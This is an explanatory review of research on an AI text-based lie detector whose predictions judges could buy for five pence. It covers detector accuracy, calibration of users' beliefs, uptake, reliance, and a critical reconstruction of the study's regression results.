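# Trust in a paid AI lie detector: beliefs about its accuracy, buying its predictions and following them

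## How well people and machines detect lies, and what well-placed trust means

Lie detection means judging, from what a person says, writes or does, whether they are trying to deceive. Police officers, insurers, recruiters and readers of online reviews all do it, usually relying only on their own impressions. Machines for detecting lies, including polygraphs, eye trackers and brain scanners, have had mixed results. The latest tools use artificial intelligence (AI) to make predictions from the text of a written or transcribed statement alone. A *flag* is the tool's prediction for one statement, either "lie" or "truth".

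Such a tool can advise a person who makes the final decision. In experiments on this arrangement, a participant called a *judge* decides whether someone else's statement is true or a lie. An *accusation* is a judge's decision that the statement is a lie, whether or not it is one. Sometimes the advice costs money. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) sold flags to judges for £0.05 each. Whether a judge should buy a flag and follow it depends on how often the tool is right and how often the judge would have been right without it.

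### People are barely better than a coin

Most of what psychologists know about human lie detection comes from simple experiments in which people lie or tell the truth and strangers judge which statements are lies. Usually half the statements are lies, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents on such experiments, in which 4,435 people tried to fool 24,483 judges. The judges, who had no special training, no polygraph and only a brief encounter with the speaker, were right 54% of the time.

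That average combines a 61% success rate at recognising truths with a 47% success rate at recognising lies, the second slightly worse than chance. With an even split of lies and truths, those rates mean that judges called about 57% of all statements true. This tendency to judge statements true more often than they are is called *truth bias*.

Bond and DePaulo found that people have some ability to tell lies from truths. The difference in how judges treat the two is of ordinary size by the standards of social psychology, but it is not much use to someone deciding about one particular statement. Looking for unusually skilled judges doesn't help either. In a follow-up analysis, covered in Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo found that individual scores cluster near 54%, that the best scores (about 75%) were no higher than luck would produce among so many judges, and that experienced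 judges had no advantage.

Why do people lean towards belief? The communication researcher Timothy Levine answers with *truth-default theory*. People passively believe what they hear, because most communication is honest, and they become suspicious only when something sets them off: an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction, a warning from a third party. Levine at first took truth bias for lazy thinking, and later came to see it as functional, since believing people is usually correct. (He chose "default" over "bias" for the theory's name partly because "bias" sounds like a fault.)

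If he is right, laboratory studies understate how accurately people judge statements in daily life, where far fewer than half of statements are lies. Levine points out that when accuracy is higher for truths than for lies, overall accuracy depends on the share of statements that are lies. If Bond and DePaulo's two rates stayed fixed, judges would be right about 60% of the time when 10 of 100 statements were lies, and about 48% of the time when 90 were.

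Bond and DePaulo offer another explanation, which emphasises that calling a statement a lie implies that the speaker is a liar. When college students rated 555 words for personality traits, "liar" came last. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare truth-default theory with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account, which holds that people weigh whatever information they have in a roughly Bayesian way (updating a prior expectation as evidence comes in). The two theories predict much the same behaviour, so ordinary experiments have trouble separating them. A machine's "lie" flag could be the third-party warning that stops people assuming honesty, as in truth-default theory, or one more piece of evidence to weigh, as in the adaptive account. On Bond and DePaulo's account, it might also make an awkward accusation easier to voice.

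People also seem not to know how poorly they detect lies. In their review of the field, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, note that professionals who routinely assess credibility are unreliable at it but confident in their skill. The evidence on laypeople is a little less direct. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 participants the predictions of a fictitious AI model and attributed part of their resistance to an overestimate of human lie detection. The researchers wrote in the 2025 abstract that participants overrated "their own" ability, but changed this to "humans'" in the 2026 version. The change matters because a person can think that people in general are good at spotting lies without thinking they are good at it themselves.

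### How a text-based detector learns, and how to read its score

A text-based detector learns from examples. Researchers first collect statements that they know, or think they know, to be truthful or deceptive; they call this knowledge *ground truth*. A program then turns each text into numbers, which may be simple counts (of words, pronouns, names or places) or embeddings, long lists of numbers that put texts of similar meaning close together. A learning algorithm fits a model that links these numbers to the labels "lie" and "truth". The model can then classify unlabelled statements.

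The model must be tested on statements it was not trained on, since it can score well on its training examples by memorising them. Von Schenk and colleagues built their detector from BERT, an open-source language model from Google, using 1,536 statements about weekend plans, half of them lies. They split the statements into five equal parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used once as the test, a method called *cross-validation*. The detector was right on about 67% of the statements.

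A single percentage like that leaves a good deal out. Suppose that a tool reads 100 statements, 50 of them lies, with these invented results:

| | Flag: "lie" | Flag: "truth" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True statements | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all predictions that are right, which is 70% here (40 plus 30 out of 100). *Precision* is the share of lie flags that are right, which is 67% (40 out of 60). *Recall* is the share of lies that the tool flags, which is 80% (40 out of 50). Precision matters most for an honest speaker, because one in three lie flags goes to someone who told the truth.

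Precision also depends heavily on how common lies are. If the same tool judges 100 statements and only 10 are lies, it still flags 8 of the 10, so recall stays at 80%. But it also flags 36 of the 90 true statements, so only 8 of its 44 lie flags are right and precision drops to 18%. Its accuracy is 62%, which gives little indication that most of its lie flags are wrong. High accuracy can also be misleading when one class is much more common than the other. Loconte, Festor and colleagues estimate that detectors average 83.6% accuracy on datasets where 90% of the statements belong to one class, but giving every statement the more common label would score 90%.

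### What detectors achieve now

The best overall estimate comes from the same review, in which Loconte, Festor and colleagues combined the results of 3,653 models on 97 datasets. They found 74.4% accuracy (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), adjusted to an even split of lies and truths. This is about 20 percentage points above Bond and DePaulo's human average, though people and models mostly judged different statements. It is also close to the roughly 70% that trained coders reach when they score transcripts by hand for details and other verbal cues. The reviewers suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%.

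More elaborate methods have not raised accuracy much. Embeddings added 1.5 points over simple linguistic counts. Transformer models (the family BERT belongs to) did 3.5 points better than older statistical models. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, did 1.2 points worse, probably because researchers mostly asked them for a verdict without giving them extra training on lies. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the language models in this comparison are old.

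The 74.4% figure probably overstates how well the models would detect lies in practice. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. A quarter of the reports relied on a collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowd workers. A model can score well on that collection by learning differences between the two groups of writers that have little to do with lying. Researchers tested fewer than a quarter of the models on a dataset other than the one used to build them. Cross-validation can't make up for that, because every part of a dataset shares the same topic and instructions.

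When researchers test detectors on new data, accuracy falls by up to 4.7 points on average, and sometimes by far more. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) asked about a thousand people to describe a real event in their lives and then rewrite the account with false details that would bring them some advantage, such as a bigger insurance payout. About a third of the words in the dishonest versions belonged to lies. An existing detector that had scored 79% on its own three datasets scored 56% on these statements and caught only 35% of the deceptive ones. The best model trained on the new statements reached 64%. Since liars commonly mix truth into their stories, these results are probably closer than the headline scores to what a paying user would get.

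In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) had people write arguments for a given claim, and counted a text as deceptive if it went against what its writer believed, even if the claim was true. Several types of model, including some that did well on older datasets, performed near chance on these texts. The researchers conclude that earlier successes mostly reflect accidents of data collection. That conclusion may be too broad, because arguments contain few of the remembered details in which honest and invented accounts of an event might differ. Models that fail on arguments could still work on accounts. But the result does show that a good score on one kind of text is little guarantee of a good score on another.

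*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that early language models judged between 67% and 99% of messages true, against 59% to 64% for people. A later model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, tended to judge some material false. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) tested it in 12 studies, and its best accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about friends. In one of the studies, according to the university's account, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), the model was right on 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, because it judged most statements to be lies. On interviews with a realistic mix of lies and truths, where people score above 70%, its accuracy was only 15.9%.

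Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, ran a larger test of whether theories of deception help language models detect lies. Four models judged 700 statements with and without passages from the literature on seven such theories, making 39,200 judgments in all. They were 54.5% accurate with the passages and 54.6% without, almost exactly Bond and DePaulo's human average. The choice of theory did change how often the models judged statements true, from 32% under one theory to 88% under truth-default theory. All four models are weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026, so 54.5% is not an upper limit on how accurately language models can detect lies.

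Accuracy also depends on the material. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah and colleagues, 2025), language models were nearly 80% accurate on transcripts of real trials, but little better than chance on hotel reviews and on opinions about friends. The models tended to treat specific detail as a sign of truth and vagueness as a sign of lying, but honest people with poor memories are often vague too. A buyer who knows only that a product is an "AI lie detector" therefore can't tell whether it will be right three times in four, as it might be on familiar material, or no more often than the buyer would be.

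### Believing in a tool and relying on it

In everyday speech, "trust" covers both a belief and an act, and a person can have the belief without acting on it, or act without the belief. Someone may expect a detector to be right 80% of the time and still not want to use it, or expect little of it and follow it anyway because they have no better idea.

A *stated belief* is the accuracy a person reports expecting from the tool, either as a percentage (an absolute belief) or in comparison with people (a relative one). *Calibration* is how closely that belief matches the tool's measured accuracy. Someone who expects 90% accuracy from a tool that is 70% accurate overestimates it by 20 percentage points. *Disclosure* means telling users the measured accuracy before they decide. It is the obvious remedy for poor calibration, but the disclosed figure can be too high because scores fall on new material.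 A seller could honestly have quoted 79% for the detector that later scored 56% in Loconte and Kleinberg's study.

Reliance is measured by what people do. *Uptake* is the share of people who request or buy a prediction when given the option, and *compliance* is the share of flags that the judge's final decision agrees with. High compliance does not prove that the flags influenced the judge, because a truth-biased judge will agree with most "truth" flags even without seeing them.

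Whether it is wise to rely on the tool depends on its true accuracy, the accuracy the judge expects of it, and the judge's own accuracy without it. For example, a judge who is right 54% of the time unaided might follow the tool whenever they expect it to be right more often than that.

| Tool's true accuracy | Accuracy the judge expects | Judge's own accuracy | Judge's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
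| 70% | 80% | 54% | Follow | Justified reliance |
| 50% | 80% | 54% | Follow | Overreliance |
| 50% | 50% | 54% | Reject | Justified rejection |
| 70% | 50% | 54% | Reject | Underreliance |

*Overreliance* means following the tool when one's own judgement is more accurate on average. *Underreliance* means rejecting the tool, or not consulting it, when the tool is more accurate on average. Because both definitions concern average accuracy, a judge who makes one false accusation by following a tool that is 70% accurate has been unlucky and has not overrelied.

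Good calibration and good choices are separate things. In the first row the judge's belief is 10 points too high and the choice is still right. A judge who expects 53% from a 55% tool is only 2 points out and chooses wrongly, though at a cost of just one correct decision in a hundred. The cost depends on the gap between tool and judge. Underreliance in the table loses 16 correct decisions per hundred, and overreliance loses 4, because a person at 54% has so little accuracy to give up. (A tool far below chance, like Gemini on those interviews, would cost much more, and none of these sums count the harm that a false accusation does to the accused.)

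The table also simplifies the judge's choice, because judges do not know that their own accuracy is 54%. Someone who correctly expects 70% accuracy from the tool but believes he would reach 75% alone will turn it down. He underrelies on the tool even though his belief about it is calibrated, so better information about the tool would not correct this. The table leaves out selective use too. A judge who could tell which flags were wrong might do better than either the judge or the tool alone.

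*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even where it would improve the decision. Von Schenk and colleagues note that people often hesitate to use algorithms that make errors, and that this resistance is strongest in emotionally charged situations. *Algorithm appreciation* is a readiness to give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person, and the evidence for it comes from more neutral tasks. Accusing someone of lying is hardly neutral, so one would expect aversion. But refusing a detector that performs at chance on the statements being judged is the right choice, whatever the motive.

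## An experiment that sold predictions for five pence

Von Schenk and colleagues ran their experiment in two stages and recruited participants for both through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In January 2022, one group, the authors, wrote true and false statements about their plans. In May 2023, a second group, the judges, read one statement each and decided whether it was a lie. Some judges could buy the tool's prediction before deciding.

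### Lies made to order

The 986 authors first described something they intended to do the next weekend and added a sentence or two to convince a reader that it was true. They learned only afterwards that they would also write a lie. Each author looked at a few other authors' activities and marked the ones they were not going to do themselves. The program picked one of the marked activities at random, and the author described it as if it were their own plan. Authors earned £2 if a judge later believed their lie.

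The lies were based on other people's plans, so the same activity could appear in both a true and a false statement, and the topic was little help in telling them apart. Two authors wrote about eating out with a sister-in-law. The truthful one planned to fetch Taco Bell and do some diamond painting afterwards, while the liar claimed to be undecided between Olive Garden and Outback Steakhouse. Length was no help either, since true and false statements were about equally long, averaging 73 words overall.

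The researchers discarded texts under 150 characters. Two research assistants then looked for statements that made no sense or ignored the instructions, and for true statements whose supporting sentences did not fit. If either of an author's two statements failed, the researchers removed both, which left 1,536 statements by 768 authors.

Nobody checked whether the writers later did what they had described. A statement was labelled "true" if its writer had been told to be truthful, so a few of the labels may be wrong. Lies that happened to be true are less of a concern, because the borrowed activities were often specific, such as a surprise birthday party for a friend's mother.

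### The tool's hits and misses

The tool was the BERT classifier described earlier. Thanks to cross-validation, every flag came from a model that had not seen the statement in training. For the second stage the researchers drew 510 statements at random, in a way that kept the tool's pattern of right and wrong answers:

| | Flag: "lie" | Flag: "truth" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 206 | 49 | 255 |
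| True statements | 120 | 135 | 255 |
| Total | 326 | 184 | 510 |

The tool classified 341 of the 510 statements correctly (66.86%). It flagged 64% of the statements as lies when only half were, so it identified 81% of the lies but only 53% of the true statements. Its "truth" flags were right more often than its "lie" flags (73% against 63%).

Judges working without the tool were right 46.47% of the time, about 20 points less often than the tool. That is not statistically different from guessing, though it is lower than the 54% that Bond and DePaulo found across many experiments. Accuracy may have been lower here because the judges had only a short text to go on, and its author had been paid to make any lie convincing.

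### What the four treatments isolate

The 2,040 judges, all US nationals, received £1.20 for taking part and another £0.50 if they judged their statement correctly. The published article gives mean earnings of £1.93, but with these amounts no judge could earn more than £1.70. The judges knew that half the statements were lies. The researchers randomly assigned 510 judges to each of four treatments.

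| Treatment | What the judge is offered | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No tool, and no mention of one until after the decision | Unaided judgement |
| Forced | A flag, free and without asking | The effect of seeing a flag, averaged over everyone |
| Blocked | A flag for £0.05, which always turns out to be unavailable; the judge pays nothing | Who wants a flag, and how they judge without one |
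| Choice | A flag for £0.05, which every buyer receives | The effect of a flag on people who want it |

Buyers in the Choice treatment may do better than non-buyers because the flags help them or because they are better judges anyway. The Blocked treatment separates these explanations by making people who ask for a flag decide without it. These people are the same sort of people as the buyers in Choice. Judges in both treatments knew that a flag might be unavailable and that they would then pay nothing, so they had the same reasons to ask.

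In Blocked, people who asked for a flag were about as accurate (48.78%) as those who did not (48.27%). The offer by itself also made no clear difference, since overall accuracy in Blocked (48.43%) was close to that in Baseline.

After deciding, each judge learned whether they had been right. They then answered five questions, four about how well the tool performs and one about how guilty they would feel over a false accusation.

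### What judges knew before they chose

*Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023), a working paper on the same experiment, includes the full instructions. They called the tool a "state-of-the-art artificially intelligent lie detection algorithm" and described its performance as "moderately better" than the average human's, but gave no accuracy figure for the tool or for people. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a later paper on disclosure in lie detection, confirms this, listing the 67% as a statistic that participants never saw.

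A judge therefore had to estimate how often the average person is right and how much "moderately" adds to that. Two judges could read the sentence correctly and still expect different accuracy from the tool. One who thinks people spot lies 55% of the time might expect 62%, while one who thinks they manage 75% might expect 85%.

In the supplement to their article, von Schenk and colleagues defend the wording by arguing that "state-of-the-art" most likely raised people's opinion of the tool, so a more neutral description would have led to even fewer purchases. That is reasonable, but "moderately better" may have lowered it. The tool beat the Baseline judges by 20 percentage points, and a reader could easily take "moderately" to mean five points.

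The instructions were much more exact about the harm an accusation does. Any accusation would cost the author £2, whether or not it was correct. (The authors' own instructions were milder: an honest author whom a judge disbelieved still had a 50% chance of getting the £2.)

### About a third of judges asked for a flag

In Blocked, 164 of the 510 judges (32.16%) tried to buy a flag. In Choice, 160 did (31.37%). Both groups had seen the same offer when they decided, so the two rates measure the same thing, and they agree closely.

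An earlier experiment by the same team had almost the same result. *Lie detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (2022), a preprint with nearly the same title as the later working paper, reported 33% uptake for a tool that was 67% accurate, while people were right 50% of the time. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes several differences in design. Each judge assessed four statements instead of one. There were no Forced or Blocked treatments, and in some treatments fact-checking protected honest authors, so that only a justified accusation cost the author money.

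The figure of about a third therefore does not seem to be specific to one sample or to the one-statement format. But the same researchers ran both experiments, with a tool of the same accuracy, and the similar results do not show what people would do with a different product or at a different price.

### What a flag was worth

For a judge who cares only about her own earnings, turning the flag down was a mistake only if it would have raised her chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. If *u* is her chance of being right without the flag and *f* is her chance with it, she expects to earn £0.50 × *u* without the flag and £0.50 × *f* − £0.05 with it. Buying the flag therefore increases her expected earnings only if *f* − *u* is greater than 0.05/0.50, or 0.10.

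For someone who would otherwise toss a coin, following every flag raises accuracy from 50% to 66.86%. The extra 16.86 points are worth 8.4p, a profit of 3.4p after the 5p price. For someone as inaccurate as the Baseline judges, the flag is worth 10.2p. The profit disappears once a judge is right 56.86% of the time unaided, and a person could easily believe they are that accurate.

The judge knows neither number, so her decision depends on what she expects them to be. The table shows how much a flag is worth to judges with different expectations, before subtracting its 5p price. A judge has a reason to buy if the flag is worth more than 5p to her.

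| Judge expects to be right unaided | Expects 60% from the tool | Expects 67% | Expects 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0p | 8.5p | 15.0p |
| 54% | 3.0p | 6.5p | 13.0p |
| 60% | 0p | 3.5p | 10.0p |
| 70% | 0p | 0p | 5.0p |

A judge who thinks she is right 60% of the time and correctly expects the tool to be right 67% of the time should still keep her five pence. The tool's prediction is worth buying only if she expects it to be considerably more accurate than her own.

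These sums treat every statement alike, but judges saw the statement on the same screen as the offer, so they could read it first and buy the prediction only if they were unsure. Suppose a judge thinks a statement is true with probability *t*, which is above one half. If she relies on her own judgment, she calls it true and is right with probability *t*. If she follows the tool, she is right with probability 0.81 × (1 − *t*) + 0.53 × *t*, because it correctly labels 81% of lies and 53% of truths. Following the tool raises her chance of being right by more than 10 points only if *t* is below about 0.55. By the same calculation, a judge who suspects a lie gains that much only if *t* is above about 0.40.

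So even a judge who knew the tool's exact error rates should have bought a flag only if she thought the statement was between 40% and 55% likely to be true. If she was more than 63% sure it was true, a lie flag should not have changed her mind, so she had no reason to buy one. (This assumes that the tool's errors are unrelated to what makes a statement look honest to her.) People with a truth bias will often be more than 63% sure after reading an ordinary paragraph about someone's weekend. The Baseline results suggest that their confidence may be misplaced, but it makes sense for people who are that confident not to buy.

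### What buyers got for their money

The sums above assume that buyers follow every flag. Judges' actual results allow three estimates of what a flag was worth in practice:

| Comparison | Accuracy with flag | Accuracy without | Gain in points | Value of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers and non-buyers in Choice | 58.13% | 47.43% | 10.7 | 5.3p |
| Buyers in Choice and people refused a flag in Blocked | 58.13% | 48.78% | 9.3 | 4.7p |
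| Everyone in Forced and everyone in Baseline | 56.47% | 46.47% | 10.0 | 5.0p |

All three are within half a penny of the price. Buyers ended up about a third of a penny ahead of non-buyers, but about a third of a penny behind people in Blocked. The comparison with Blocked is fairer because people in that group had also wanted a flag, but the estimate is rough, with only about 160 people on each side. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 20 points.

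(The article's table gives 58.13% both as the buyers' accuracy and as the share of them who made an accusation. It looks like a copying error, but the treatment's totals confirm both figures. By coincidence, 93 of the 160 buyers were right and 93 made an accusation.)

Buyers were less accurate than the tool, which was right 66.86% of the time. They followed 88% of its predictions, and if the ones they rejected were as accurate as the rest, rejecting them would by itself lower the buyers' expected accuracy to about 63%. The remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance in a group of 160.

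### Does low uptake show algorithm aversion?

Von Schenk and colleagues argue that it would have made sense to use the tool because it was better than people at detecting lies. Only about a third of judges tried to, which they say fits a large literature on people's reluctance to rely on algorithms. They are partly right. By this report's definition, which concerns accuracy and ignores price, the judges who declined were underrelying on the tool. A judge who did no better than chance gave up 17 percentage points of accuracy, and an expected profit of 3.4p, by not buying a flag and following it.

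However, people may have declined to buy the predictions for reasons other than algorithm aversion. A judge who thought she was about average and took "moderately better" to mean less than 10 points better was right not to buy, given the information she had, even if she had no dislike of algorithms.

Overconfidence would also keep people from buying. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people generally preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's, but that the preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. The judges in the lie-detection experiment were also choosing between an algorithm and their own estimate. Some may have been attached to their own judgement and would have turned down a human expert just as readily.

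People may also undervalue information whatever its source. *Belief updating and the demand for information* (Ambuehl and Li, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment on how people value imperfect signals. Participants responded too little when a signal became more informative, and so undervalued good information. They particularly liked signals that might settle a question for certain, which a flag that is wrong one time in three cannot do.

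Concern for the author may also have put judges off buying. If a judge who would otherwise call the statement true buys a flag and follows it, she gains 3.4p on average. But the flag will be "lie" 64% of the time, and each accusation costs the author £2, so she expects to cost the author about £1.28. She needs to care only a little about the author for the purchase to look like a bad idea. The evidence for this explanation is weak, since the guilt that judges said they would feel did not predict whether they asked for a flag. Still, the question was asked after the event and was specifically about guilt over false accusations, so it may miss a general reluctance to take money from someone.

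To separate aversion to algorithms from the other explanations, the experiment would need another treatment in which judges could buy a prediction of the same quality, at the same price, from a person. That comparison is close to the original meaning of "algorithm aversion", which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used for people's resistance to algorithms in forecasting, where they often choose an inferior human forecast over a superior algorithm's. Von Schenk and colleagues offered no human adviser, so we cannot tell from their uptake figure whether judges would have preferred one.

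Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes between aversion that comes from believing algorithms are less able and a dislike of using them that persists even when the person thinks they are just as able. Better information might correct the first kind but not the second. Antoniou asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and found no systematic preference for the human answers. Evaluating these answers is very different from accusing someone of lying, so aversion could still play a role in lie detection, but it shouldn't be assumed.

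### One price, one bonus

A judge who declined to buy a prediction at 5p might have paid 4p, or might not have wanted it even for free. The first judge thought it was worth almost the asking price and the second may be averse to using it, but the experiment does not distinguish between them. Buyers are just as hard to tell apart. Some may have expected a large gain, while others may have been curious enough about what the tool would predict to spend 5p.

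*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used a standard method to find the most that each person would pay. Participants bid for the chance to do a task with an AI tool and earn $0.50 if they succeeded. The computer then drew a price at random, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and went ahead with the task. Because the bid decides only whether a person buys, and not how much they pay, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the chance is worth to them. Bids like these from the judges could be compared with the accuracy each judge expected from the tool and from themselves. A bid of nothing from a judge who expected a gain of 20 points in accuracy would be much better evidence of aversion than a refusal to buy a prediction at 5p.

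Von Schenk and colleagues acknowledge the limits of testing a single, modest price and suggest trying others, from zero to well above £0.05. They expect a free tool might attract more users but be followed less, because people who have paid nothing feel less committed to the advice. The Forced treatment does not test this, since its judges got the flag for free but could not choose whether to receive it.

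The size of the bonus could matter as much as the price. In the self-interested calculation, a £5 bonus would cut the gain needed to justify a 5p flag from 10 points to one, so nearly everyone who thought the tool better than themselves should buy. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found, using a different kind of task, that participants asked for AI advice substantially less often when money was at stake. If judges of lies behave the same way, a larger bonus could lower uptake even though it makes a flag worth more.

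## Whether beliefs about accuracy predict buying

The judges in the £0.05 experiment never named a price, but each said how accurate they thought the tool was. If people turn down flags because they expect them to be inaccurate, judges who thought the tool was more accurate should have been more likely to ask for one. Von Schenk and colleagues tested this among the 1,020 judges in the Blocked and Choice treatments, 324 of whom asked for a flag.

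### Five questions at the end

Two of the five questions asked judges to estimate, as percentages, how often the tool is right and how often it wrongly predicts a lie. Two more asked them to compare the tool with the average human and with themselves, on a scale from −5 (the person is better) to +5 (the tool is better). The fifth asked how guilty they would feel over a false accusation, again from −5 to +5.

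For each question, the researchers ran a separate logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome (here, asking for a flag) changes with another quantity (here, the judge's answer). They rescaled all the answers to run from 0 to 1, so an effect of 0.28 means that a judge whose answer is 0.1 higher is about 2.8 percentage points more likely to ask for a flag.

| Judge's answer | Average effect on asking (standard error) | Change in uptake per standard deviation |
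|---|---|---|
| Tool's accuracy | −0.047 (0.075) | −0.9 points |
| Tool's false accusations | −0.157 (0.070) | −3.25 points |
| Tool against the average human | 0.280 (0.062) | +6.45 points |
| Tool against oneself | 0.195 (0.060) | +4.71 points |
| Guilt over a false accusation | −0.012 (0.044) | −0.4 points |

(The researchers calculated the last column only for the three effects that were statistically significant. The figures for accuracy and guilt are estimates from the published standard errors.)

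Judges asked for flags more often if they thought the tool was better than people or better than themselves, and less often if they expected many false accusations. But judges who expected the tool to be more accurate were no more likely to buy flags.

A flag is worth its price only if it makes the judge at least ten percentage points more accurate, so a judge who expects 80% accuracy from both the tool and herself has no reason to buy one.

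By that reasoning, judges' comparison of the tool with themselves should predict buying best, but their comparison of it with the average human did slightly better. The difference between the two effects (1.7 points) is about as large as the standard error of either, so it may be due to chance. Alternatively, the question about the average human may have partly measured whether judges believed the instructions, which had described the tool as "moderately better" than the average human. Judges who doubted that description would have had a good reason not to buy.

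The result for false accusations is the weakest of the three. Its p-value is about 0.03, and with five exploratory questions, the probability of at least one p-value that low by chance is roughly one in eight.

Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a lie detector might let people shift the blame for an accusation onto the machine. If judges bought predictions for that reason, those who expected to feel guilty should have bought more. They didn't, and the estimate rules out a difference in uptake of more than ten percentage points between the two ends of the guilt scale. The researchers conclude that judges buy predictions partly because they want to judge accurately, not only to shift blame. The regressions support that conclusion, but they don't show that accuracy explains most of the buying.

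### Even enthusiasts mostly declined

The strongest predictor of buying was how judges rated the tool's accuracy against the average human's. The effect was statistically solid, but the rating was a weak guide to who would buy. Based on the raw regression coefficients in the working paper by von Schenk and colleagues, a judge who answered −5 had a predicted 19% chance of paying five pence for a flag, compared with 31% at 0 and 47% at +5. Even judges who gave the tool the highest possible rating were more likely than not to decline.

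A more general measure is the log-likelihood, which shows how probable a model makes the choices that people actually made. It is always negative here, and values closer to zero are better. A model that ignores every answer and gives each judge the same 31.8% chance of asking has a log-likelihood of −637.58. Adding the comparison with the average human raises it to −627.82. McFadden's pseudo R-squared, a common summary of such models, expresses the improvement as a share of the distance to zero:

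1 − (627.82 / 637.58) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%

The comparison with oneself achieves 0.8%, expected false accusations 0.4%, and expected accuracy and guilt each less than 0.1%. In probability terms, a model that uses none of the answers gives a judge's actual choice a geometric mean probability of 53.5%, and adding the answers to the best question raises this to 54.0%.

Beliefs about the tool could play a real part in the decision to buy and still be nearly useless for predicting who buys. Pseudo R-squared values are usually low, and a single purchase by one person is hard to predict. The value of a flag also depended on how sure the judge was about the statement, which none of the five questions covered.

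If someone's opinion of the tool affects the decision to buy this little, an inaccurate tool that people trust will sell at a fairly similar rate to an accurate one that they distrust. Von Schenk and colleagues therefore seem too hopeful when they see "an encouraging signal" in these results. They reason that uptake depends on perceived performance, which suggests that individuals may use lie detectors somewhat responsibly.

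### An explanation that points the wrong way

The researchers use a correlation to explain why expected accuracy did not predict buying. Judges who gave the tool a high percentage also tended to give higher answers when comparing it with themselves (the rank correlation was 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The researchers infer that people who think the tool performs well are also convinced that they can outperform it, and so prefer to judge for themselves.

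That explanation works only if a high answer on the comparison means "I am better". The article describes the scale the other way round, with +5 favoring the tool. The regression fits that description, since judges with higher answers bought more flags, and the researchers take this to mean that people buy when they think the tool outperforms them. With this coding, the correlation means that judges who rate the tool as accurate also, unsurprisingly, tend to rate it above themselves. The correlation therefore can't explain why they didn't buy.

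If the coding was in fact reversed, the explanation would hold, but the positive coefficient would mean that people buy more flags the more they think they outperform the tool. That would reverse one of the article's main findings, so the explanation and the finding cannot both be correct.

The note under the regression table garbles the scale, labelling one end "oneself the algorithm is better" and the other "the algorithm oneself is better". This looks like two drafts of a sentence run together, and the working paper has the same error. The main text describes the scale clearly, and the positive coefficient makes far more sense under that description, so the mistake is probably in the note.

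The null result also fits well with an effect too small for the experiment to detect. Expected accuracy correlated only weakly (0.21) with how favorably judges compared the tool with themselves. Suppose that expecting high accuracy encourages buying only by improving that comparison. A judge whose expected accuracy was one standard deviation higher would then be about 0.21 standard deviations higher on the comparison, and so about one percentage point more likely to buy (0.21 × 4.71). The 95% confidence interval for the effect of expected accuracy, roughly −4 to +2 points per standard deviation, includes a one-point effect but excludes a positive effect as large as that of the comparison questions.

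The two answers were probably so loosely connected because the judges had no common standard for comparison, since nobody had told them how often people are right. An accuracy of 65% sounds poor to someone who believes that people catch most lies, but impressive to someone who knows the research.

### What the average judge seems to have believed

Neither the article nor the working paper reports the average answer to any of the questions, so readers can't directly check whether judges underestimated the tool. But they can roughly estimate the averages from the working paper's regressions.

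In a logistic regression, the log-odds of asking for a flag (the logarithm of the chance of asking divided by the chance of not asking) equal a constant plus a slope times the answer. Over all the judges, the log-odds were ln(324/696), or −0.765. For expected accuracy the working paper gives a constant of −0.633 and a slope of −0.0022 per percentage point. If *a* is the average answer, then approximately

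−0.765 = −0.633 − 0.0022 × *a*

which makes *a* about 60%. The same method gives the other averages:

| Question | Average answer (reconstructed) | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's accuracy | About 60% | 67% |
| Tool's false accusations | About 44% | 37% of lie flags were wrong; 47% of true statements got one |
| Tool against the average human | About level | Tool about 20 points better |
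| Tool against oneself | About level | Tool about 20 points better |

The judges' average estimate of accuracy was only about seven points too low. But the standard errors imply that the estimates had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so many judges were far off in one direction or the other.

It is hard to say whether judges overestimated or underestimated how often the tool makes false accusations, because the question can be read in more than one way. The question was how frequently the tool "incorrectly predicts a lie although it is actually a true statement". A judge could take that to mean the share of lie flags that are wrong or the share of true statements that the tool flags as lies. The judges' estimate of 44% falls between the correct answers for these two readings.

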